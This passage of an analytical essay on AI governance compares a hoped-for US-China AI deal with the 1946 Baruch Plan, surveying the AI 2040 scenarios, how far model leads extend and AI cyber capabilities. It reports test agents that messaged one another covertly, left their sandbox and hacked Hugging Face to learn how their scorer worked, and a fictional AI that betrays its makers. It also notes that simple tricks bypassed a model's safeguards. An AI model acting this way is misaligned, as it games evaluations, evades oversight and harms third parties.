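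These stages are fairer than those of 1946, when the Soviet Union would have had to disclose its uranium long before the United States gave up its bombs. But China accepts the treaty because its own AI, which does not share its makers' goals, has secretly agreed to betray them in exchange for resources in distant space. Around 2030 the AI helps bring down the Chinese government, and the world ends up with a federal government that carries the United Nations name but is plainly under American control. This is close to Bostrom's singleton. China never gets a real chance to refuse, so the ending is poor evidence that a government in its position would agree.

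The team did not recommend this ending. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares it to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. He says the team included it to show that things could in theory turn out well.

### The deal of 2029 in *AI 2040*

The same group, the AI Futures Project, published its recommendation, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. In it, governments delay superintelligence until 2040 through a deal they make "only in the nick of time". The group calls this course Plan A. Hamamoto (2026), *What Is AI 2040?*, an article from a Japanese consultancy, gives the fullest outline of the plot.

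In the scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander partly wrote and introduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. Alexander writes that several "Mythos moments" have convinced the government that it is losing control. The phrase refers to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that alarmed the American government in 2026. After taking office in 2029, the winner calls for an end to the "mad race" and offers to work with other countries on a slower course. China accepts.

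During the first year, both countries declare their large holdings of chips, let in each other's inspectors and stop training new models. Most of the world joins them in a body called the Consortium. AI development restarts in 2030, more slowly and in public view. It pauses in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, to give researchers time to make sure more powerful systems will do what people want. Careful development toward superintelligence resumes in 2040.

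In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived around 2030 without the deal. The window therefore lasts a year or two, from when voters and politicians become alarmed until AI can improve itself without much human help. Governments have to agree before anyone has the most dangerous technology, whereas in 1946 they were negotiating over a weapon that already existed, and the talks would still have had some purpose after the first Soviet test. The demonstrations that alarm governments in the scenario come from weaker systems, so they have to treat them as a warning of something worse.

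The deal in the scenario depends on the United States being ahead and on both governments being alarmed about AI. The American lead gives China a reason to want a deal, and the United States is frightened enough to offer one despite being ahead. The Chinese government is worried about job losses, unrest and AI that nobody controls, and about what the United States might do if it got superintelligence first. Alexander adds that China is losing the race, so a tie that both sides enforce would be an improvement for it.

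The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, and it refused. Plan A differs partly in what the weaker side gets at the start. Under the American plans of 1946, the United States would have shared its most valuable secrets only in the last stage. Under Plan A, companies everywhere publish almost all their AI research from 2030, so Chinese companies can catch up within a few years. If the United States then left the deal, China would keep most of what it had learned. That makes it much easier to believe China would accept, but the United States would have to give away a large part of its lead early on.

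### References to 1946 and mere resemblance

The plot of *AI 2040* resembles the story of 1946, but the scenario draws mostly on other history. Its chapter on the deal opens with Ronald Reagan's motto "Trust, but verify", from the arms control of the 1980s. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a leading power restrained itself to get a deal. He thought Plan A would in practice look more like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Hundreds of officials would be in constant contact, as the wartime staffs were, instead of signing a document and going home. He pointed out that the wartime allies managed this while Soviet spies were reporting on the Manhattan Project.

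The United States and the Soviet Union also had a common enemy in Germany, but by the end of 1946, the year after its defeat, they were deadlocked over the bomb. For the comparison to work, uncontrolled AI has to frighten rival governments as much as Germany frightened those two, and for longer. Kokotajlo believes it could, because he thinks AI is much more likely than a nuclear arsenal to turn on the country that owns it.

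Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, launched the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in 2024. The coalition wants the United States and China to lead the way to a global treaty on AI, and it has tried to persuade people close to Donald Trump that he should propose one, as Truman did for the bomb in 1946. It treats the Baruch Plan as proof that a leading power can make such an offer. It has also suggested drafting the treaty in a convention that no single government could block, modeled on the one that wrote the American constitution. This deals with the veto, but the Soviet Union had other reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan, and a country that expects to be outvoted may not attend. The coalition's name is also awkward in Beijing, where officials may remember the plan the way Molotov described it, as a means of keeping the American monopoly on the bomb.

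### Scenarios in which the window stays shut

*AI 2040* also includes shorter scenarios for other choices the president might make in 2029. In Plan C, the president spends a year in talks with China, other governments and the heads of AI companies. China insists on verifying US compliance itself, but the United States will not let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading American company pauses briefly, then resumes the race as its competitors catch up. Both governments can see the danger, but the talks fail over inspection, and here it is the more open country that refuses it.

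Plan B resembles Aschenbrenner's proposed strategy, with sabotage added. The president forms an American-led coalition, offers AI to countries that follow its rules and treats the rest as adversaries. The two sides move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president must choose between handing control to AI systems and risking war. The team thinks China would fight back before conceding defeat, whereas Aschenbrenner expected it to negotiate.

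In Plan D, the scenario the team considers most likely, the president promises light regulation. AI systems can do the work of human programmers by early 2030, and superintelligence follows about a year later. China, Russia, India, Europe and Brazil all come to fear American domination, but the US government never proposes international control.

A window could also fail to open because AI never becomes frightening enough. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, includes "The Plateau" as one of its five scenarios. By 2026 in this scenario, a shortage of training data is holding back progress, AI models still fail at basic reasoning and American investment stalls. People turn to smaller, cheaper models that they can run locally. AI did not stall by 2026, so a plateau would have to start later, if it happens at all.

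| Scenario | What triggers the offer | Who leads | What the leader offers | Why the rival accepts | How long the window lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's account of 1946 | Sole possession of the bomb | United States | International control without a veto | It refuses | About four years | The Soviet Union gets the bomb |
| *Situational Awareness* | A lead that China cannot close | United States and its allies | Non-interference and shared benefits | It has no hope of winning | As long as the lead lasts | Limits on the spread of dangerous AI |
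| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | American control of a superintelligence | United States | An end to the arms race and AIs that cannot break the treaty | Its own AI has changed sides | Some months in 2028 | The Chinese government falls |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Several shocks and an election | United States | Inspection on both sides, shared research and slower progress | It is behind and has similar fears | A year or two | Superintelligence in 2040 |
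| *AI 2040*, Plan C | Public alarm | United States | Talks on a slowdown | No agreement on inspectors | About a year of talks | The race resumes |
| *AI 2040*, Plan D | Nothing | United States | Nothing | There is no offer | There is none | Superintelligence by early 2031 |
| "The Plateau" | Nothing, because progress stalls | Nobody | Nothing | There is no offer | There is none | Smaller, cheaper models spread |

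Of the two successful deals in the AI Futures Project's scenarios, the one in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* belongs to the alternative branch of a forecast, while the one in *AI 2040* is a recommendation. Only what follows from the *AI 2040* deal is a prediction. Alexander explains that the United States is wise "by narrative fiat" in that scenario, while other countries have to behave believably, so only China's acceptance of the deal is meant to be realistic, not the American offer.

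Mowshowitz reports that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique drafts, complained that it is hard to tell what the team recommends from what it added for realism. The team accepted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that it could have done better on this.

### The case for having a plan ready

Alexander defends Plan A with an argument from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens only in a crisis and that the result depends on which plans are ready at the time. On this view, it matters little that Plan A looks impossible now. Alexander challenges the plan's opponents to say what they think the government will do once the crisis is obvious, and whether they would prefer that.

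The events of 1945 support part of this argument. The American government had no agreed plan when the war ended, and it took ten months to present one to the UN. By then Americans were less willing to trust the Soviet Union. A finished plan in August 1945 would have saved most of that time, though Stalin would still have wanted a bomb.

Mowshowitz gives the Covid-19 pandemic as a more recent example. In January 2020 hardly anyone expected months of lockdown or trillions of dollars in government payments, but both came soon afterwards. He thinks more planning in those first weeks would have been extremely valuable. The pandemic is good evidence that a frightened government will do things it had ruled out. It is much weaker evidence that two frightened governments will trust each other, because each could impose a lockdown without getting a rival's permission or inspecting its hospitals.

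A crisis can also produce a policy the planners did not want. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why an alarmed government would not just take over the AI companies, which it may already have the legal power to do. The reader expected the simplest answer to win an election about AI, and doubted that most politicians would connect the problem with China. Another reader in a discussion of the scenario agreed that political will might appear suddenly, but thought Plan A was the wrong plan to have ready. This reader wanted to stop researchers from sharing discoveries, whereas Plan A requires them to publish. Kokotajlo replied that he was open to stricter measures if the will for them appeared.

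In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested agreeing in advance on a list of events that would count as a crisis, such as unemployment above 25%. Both people who doubt the danger and people who fear AI could accept the list, since the doubters expect none of the events to occur and the others expect several. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would keep it, since people have already crossed many supposed red lines with little thought.

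### Can a scenario assume the politics it needs?

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story because it thinks that most AI policies turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. It calls this test "scenario scrutiny". Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on.

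He argues that the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still find no deal that suits them both. They would have to settle who keeps the lead, who sees the most advanced research and who inspects sites with links to the military. Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it algorithms and time to catch up, and he thinks Washington would reject the deal for the same reason. If the deal preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. The Baruch Plan had this problem too. The United States would have handed over its bombs late in the process, which reassured the Senate but was one of the things that made Moscow suspicious.

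Friedman also thinks the scenario misjudges politics inside each country, because it assumes that the United States can direct industry as China does and that China can be as open as the United States. An American president cannot simply order private companies, Congress and the courts to rebuild an industry, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China would have to accept outside auditors and independent checks, which its system handles badly.

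Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, made a similar criticism, calling the plan politically naive. The team replied that China would agree mainly because its present course is terrible for it, and that Chinese leaders will realise this as AI improves and the United States stays ahead. Friedman rejects this kind of answer because it treats disagreement as ignorance. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. What Stalin learned about the bomb in 1945 made him want one, which supports Friedman's objection.

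The team replied to the complaint that a detailed plan can't anticipate events by pointing to the Normandy landings, whose planners knew their plans would soon be out of date but still needed them. The team argues that other ways of recommending AI policy are worse because they let people avoid saying what they expect to happen. Kokotajlo has also said that recommending the right policy is good even when the audience probably won't listen.

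These replies justify writing the scenario, but they do not answer Friedman's main point, because a story that begins with a signed deal cannot show that anyone would sign it. It can show whether the deal would work, for example whether a hidden project could overtake the public ones. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had the same limitation, since it explained in detail how control would work but left most of the timetable to negotiators.

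### The odds that the authors give

The team does not expect Plan A to happen. According to Hamamoto, five of the authors put the chance at 3 to 15%, a range Friedman also reports. Hamamoto adds that all five consider Plan D the most likely course, at 25 to 50%. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, based on an interview from late July 2026, gives a range of 5 to 20% for Plan A "or something like it". A few days later, Kokotajlo's interviewer at Lawfare said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He had also lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20%.

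A deal would also have to last. Friedman reports that the team's own analysis gives a chance of about 48% that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If so, the chance that it stays in good order for ten years is 52%, and the chance that governments both make the deal and keep it is

0.03 × 0.52 ≈ 1.6% at the low end and 0.15 × 0.52 ≈ 7.8% at the high end.

The range from 80,000 Hours gives a result of about 2.6 to 10.4%. These figures are rough because the multiplication uses one estimate of the deal's durability for all the authors, who may disagree about it. A deal that broke down after eight years might also have achieved much of its purpose. But Plan A needs about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040, so a deal that held for ten years would still fall slightly short.

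Alexander expects the deal to be fragile because of the history of arms control. The American and Russian agreements on long-range nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its part in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The deal's fragility is his main reason not to stop AI development altogether. He argues that if the deal will probably end one day, the two countries should use it to make AI safe while it lasts.

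A plan can still be worth recommending even if it probably won't happen. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates that the chance of preventing AI from taking over is 72% under Plan A and 25% under Plan D. If a campaign moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by 0.01 × (72 − 25), or about half a percentage point. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better. Anyone who thinks AI is unlikely to take over under Plan D would expect a much smaller gain, and would have to weigh it against the drawbacks of a long slowdown.

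Since publishing the scenario, the team has put less emphasis on a single moment of agreement. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States would be more likely to get an agreement if it had already adopted a good version of the rules at home. In August 2026 the team proposed several such rules, including a temporary pause on improving the most capable models and limits on which models companies can use to automate AI research. Friedman also wants to begin with smaller steps, such as narrow obligations and limited inspections that either side can reverse. If American rules came first, the two countries would have less to settle during a crisis, and China could see whether the United States kept to its own limits before deciding whether to accept them.

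## Does anyone in AI hold an advantage like the American monopoly?

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Many AI companies have capable models, and they differ only in how good those models are. At the end of 2026 three American companies are close together at the top. The best Chinese models match what those companies had three to seven months earlier, depending on the test. Whether this lead is a unilateral advantage depends on what the American companies can do in that time.

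### How far ahead the leaders are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose makers keep the weights private. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a general index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out. Moonshot had sold access to the model since 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when it was only about 52 days behind.

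Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, the gap between open and closed models is also a rough measure of the American lead over China. It is only rough because some open-weight models are American. The best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date, further behind than Kimi. The method also cannot predict when Moonshot will match Claude Fable 5.2, which led on 3 December with a score of 368 to Kimi's 337.

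The measured gap between open-weight models and the leader depends heavily on the choice of tests. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, changed its main index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, more easily than to a private one. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, also found a wider gap on private tests. Raschka's figure of three months may therefore be too short. Even so, Kimi came first among all models on tasks in a computer's command line, one of the nine tests in the new index. On scientific research tasks it scored 34%, against 63% for the leader.

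The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared closed models with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), made a similar comparison with earlier Chinese models and found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025.

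| Source | What it measures | How far behind open-weight models are |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best Chinese model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
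| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 months |

Even the longest of these gaps is about a fifth of the 49 months that the American atomic monopoly lasted.

### Who leads, and over whom

Among the American companies, a lead can disappear in weeks. On 27 October Google's best model scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's new index, eight points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On 17 November OpenAI took second place (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which scored 61 and came third behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). None of the three could count on keeping a lead over the other two through even a short negotiation.

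The lead over the rest of the world is also short, since any government with enough compute can download and run Kimi. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the leaders at the end of 2025. But a European government that only wants to use a strong model does not have to wait for a European company to make one.

These measurements exclude unreleased models. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders, so a comparison of publicly available models would have left it out. The true American lead could be some months longer, although Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

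A hidden lead is of little use in bargaining. In 1946 secrecy made the American stockpile look larger than it was, but keeping a model unreleased makes its owner look weaker than it is. A company could demonstrate the model to a rival government, but that government would then learn what was possible and how urgently it needed to catch up.

### Shares of compute

The United States has a much clearer lead in compute than in models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated that the country had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total, so the American lead is more certain than its size. Negele and colleagues put Europe's share of AI computing infrastructure at 5%.

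Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Publishing the weights allowed other organisations to run the model on their own chips, which solved the problem of serving customers but did not give Moonshot more compute to train its next model.

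Compute is the part of the American lead that most resembles the Combined Development Trust's control of uranium in the 1940s, because it takes years to build up. Groves overestimated what control of rich ore could achieve because he did not expect Stalin to mine poor ore at any cost. Anyone relying on chip controls could similarly underestimate a government willing to use more chips of lower quality or get more out of each one.

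### What the US government controls

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the factories that made the material for them, so a president could offer to give them up, subject to the Senate's approval. Today the leading AI models belong to companies, and the government's power over them is new and poorly defined.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. On 23 June Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the two withdrawn models on 1 July. At the government's request,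 OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

These episodes show that the government can stop a sale at short notice, but not that it can direct research inside a company. The difference matters most in an intelligence explosion, because a company could use an unreleased model to do AI research and pull ahead without selling anything. To offer its lead to an international body, a government would have to bind several companies by law and know what they were withholding.

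The government has more experience controlling chips. It first imposed broad limits on China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration wanted to hold China back, while several of Donald Trump's advisers thought America would win by getting the world to run on American hardware. If America sold advanced chips to China as part of that second strategy, it would reduce any bargaining power it had from its lead in compute.

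### A three-month lead and a twelve-month negotiation

From the creation of the UN commission to its vote, the diplomacy of 1946 took about twelve months, inside a monopoly of 49 months:

49 ÷ 12 ≈ 4.1 for the atomic monopoly, and 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 for a three-month lead in AI.

The American government could have held the whole negotiation four times before the Soviet Union tested a bomb. At the same pace, an AI leader with the three-month lead that Raschka gives would have completed a quarter of it before its rival matched the model that started the talks. With the six to seven months that Barry found in cybersecurity, it would have completed a little more than half. Governments can negotiate faster than they did in 1946, but with a three-month lead they would have to finish in three weeks to have the same margin as the United States had.

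This arithmetic treats each lead as a period that ends, which is not quite right for AI. The atomic monopoly ended on the day the Soviet Union tested a bomb. An AI company that keeps improving its models can stay three months ahead for years, even though competitors match each new ability after three months.

If a leader in this position stops work to show good faith when talks begin, it loses its lead within the first few months. Continuing preserves the lead, but the leader is then still building the systems the talks are meant to restrain, and its rival may suspect that the talks are a cover. The United States had a milder form of this problem in 1946. It kept making and testing bombs, but it could have stopped production and still had the world's only bombs for more than two years after the vote.

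### If AI speeds up AI research

The best argument that a short lead could still be decisive comes from the intelligence explosion. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart, and research runs ten times as fast once AI matches the best human experts. When the second company reaches that point, the first will have had three months of faster research, so its three-month lead will amount to 30 months of research at the old pace.

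In the default forecast of *AI 2040*, superintelligence reportedly arrives only two months after AI that outperforms top experts. A leader with a three-month lead would reach superintelligence a month before its rival had AI that outperforms top experts, and would be the only one with superintelligence for three months. If the lead were only 64 days, as with Kimi, the rival's AI would start to outperform top experts at about the time the leader reached superintelligence.

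There is some evidence that progress is speeding up. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. If research in general had sped up that much, three months would now bring as much progress as 21 months did at the earlier pace. But the figures come from one company, and better prediction of code does not translate directly into power over a rival.

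Chinese companies seem to have sped up as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated an average gap of about three months in October 2025, and Raschka found about the same in December 2026, though on a different index. If the whole field is moving faster, a constant gap in months means a growing gap in ability. The constant gap also suggests that the leaders have not yet found a way to speed up that others cannot soon copy.

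Others expect a slower course. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. If full automation does arrive in 2040, rivals have about fourteen years to catch up, and a three-month lead in 2026 is weak evidence of who will be ahead by then. A 20% chance of the faster course is still high enough for a government to plan for.

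Theft could also shorten the time the leader stays ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews the work of the philosopher Toby Ord, who drew this lesson from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. A thief can take more from an AI company than a spy could from Los Alamos, because stolen weights are a finished model. The five-to-one difference in compute would still limit how many copies of the model a rival could run and how many experiments it could do.

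### What would make a lead decisive

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader in AI has to turn a better model into something rivals cannot resist, such as a new weapon or control of their computer networks. It has to do this before they catch up, and be confident enough of its position to act. The United States, with about ten atomic bombs in 1946, met none of these conditions securely.

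The idea has still influenced American policy. Transformer describes how, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people in Washington combined it with the beliefs that human-level AI was close and would arrive suddenly. If all three beliefs are true, slowing China by even a few months is very valuable.

Critics of this reasoning point out that the Chinese government does not appear to be in the same race. Its main plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention superintelligence, and it has made no concerted effort to bring the country's compute under central control. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If that is right, countries will gain from using AI widely, and being first may never bring lasting dominance. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could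 become true, because each side would race believing the other already was.

China's priorities are good evidence that an American lead frightens Beijing less than Americans tend to assume. They are weaker evidence of what Beijing would do after a shock, because a shock can change priorities quickly, as it did when Stalin ordered his crash atomic bomb programme in the same month as Hiroshima.

### Would a rival let the leader win?

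AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any attempt at dominance before it succeeded. A government that saw its rival approaching superintelligence could begin with covert cyberattacks on the training of the new model. If those failed, it could attack power supplies or data centres. Each government would hold back because it knew its rivals could do this. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

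This would remove the unilateral advantage, since the leader could never use its lead. It would also give both sides a reason to agree on limits, because each could stop the other, so neither could safely go ahead alone.

Sabotage is easier in one way than it was in the 1940s. American generals who wanted to attack the Soviet atomic programme did not know where to aim, whereas a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and is hard to hide from satellites. But the attacker also needs to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that one government cannot reliably see how close another is to superintelligence, so it might miss the moment or attack over a false alarm. The history of the bomb supports his argument, since the CIA's estimate of when the Soviets would test one was wrong by years. An advance in AI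 might come from a better algorithm, which leaves no trace like the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld.

An attack might also achieve little. Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but copies of the weights and the knowledge of how to train them survive elsewhere, so the attacker only delays its rival and risks war with a nuclear power, as in Plan B of *AI 2040*. The threat of sabotage probably makes any leader less likely to win peacefully, but it is too unreliable to replace an agreement.

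### Cyberattack as a usable lead

The AI ability that most resembles a usable advantage today is cyberattack. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The models had advantages that a real attacker might lack. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

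A government could use this kind of advantage in ways it could never use an atomic bomb. It might well break into a rival's ministries over a dispute too small to make a nuclear threat believable, and it could do so secretly and stop at any point. It could also spy on or sabotage the rival's AI programme, which would help it extend its lead.

The advantage does not last long, however. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall cyber score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). By August, Z.ai was reporting that its GLM-5.3 had beaten two leading American models on a test of finding known flaws, though it still trailed them at building attacks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In December, AISI found that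 Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 appeared.

Anthropic has already tried using such a lead for defence. It let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. They found more than 10,000, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which was published through Anthropic. The head start lasted about five months. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, a model from Anthropic's competitor Z.ai, could also build complete attacks on its own. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of tests.

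Five months was long enough to repair a lot of software, and a government could do serious damage to a rival in that time. But a rival that discovers an attack also learns which flaws to fix, and stealing its files or breaking its servers would not force it to accept inspectors. The leader would still need the rival's consent to a system of international control, and a recent cyberattack would make that harder to get.

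## Has AI produced a shared alarm like that of 1945?

No government or AI company can yet force its rivals to accept international control, so an agreement would have to depend largely on shared alarm. Events in 2026 gave governments several reasons for alarm, the strangest of which was a cyberattack that no person had ordered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, and had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test. It ran the models as agents, each working through its task by itself, over many steps, on an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, where they looked for anything that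 might help them pass. By 11 July they were breaking into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. Some noted in their recorded reasoning that another company's systems were outside their task, but went ahead anyway. The attack gained them nothing, because the scorer did not contain the check they were trying to bypass.

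The investigators had so much to read that they gave a lot of the work to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. But the broad outline is secure, because OpenAI and Hugging Face published their own accounts, which are consistent with it.

The damage was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and login credentials, and copied private test data into a public dataset. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts, though it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. OpenAI's customers lost no data or service. OpenAI still called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, because capable agents had worked around technical controls and taken dangerous actions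 without human direction.

For governments, the most worrying part may be how long it took to find out who was responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own model on 20 July and admitted it publicly the next day. If a Chinese company's agents had broken into an American bank in the same way, officials in Washington might have had to choose a response before anyone could tell them it was an accident.

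Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how serious this was. In a separate incident, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

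### Attacks by people using AI

People using AI to attack others have probably done more harm than AI agents acting on their own. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Investigators think many of them involved AI, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

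The British agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic control all suffered outages in mid-November, the companies and the government found no evidence of a cyberattack. Harm from cyberattacks is spread across thousands of separate victims over many months, which gives each victim a reason to repair its software but does not obviously give the United States a reason to sign a treaty with China.

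### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 and achieved little. Singer (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted an end to controls on chip exports.

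The United States and China tried again in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing, the delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they also agreed to begin a new round of safety talks. This agreement came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have started the talks, although it may have given them a more urgent subject.

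On 20 September Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

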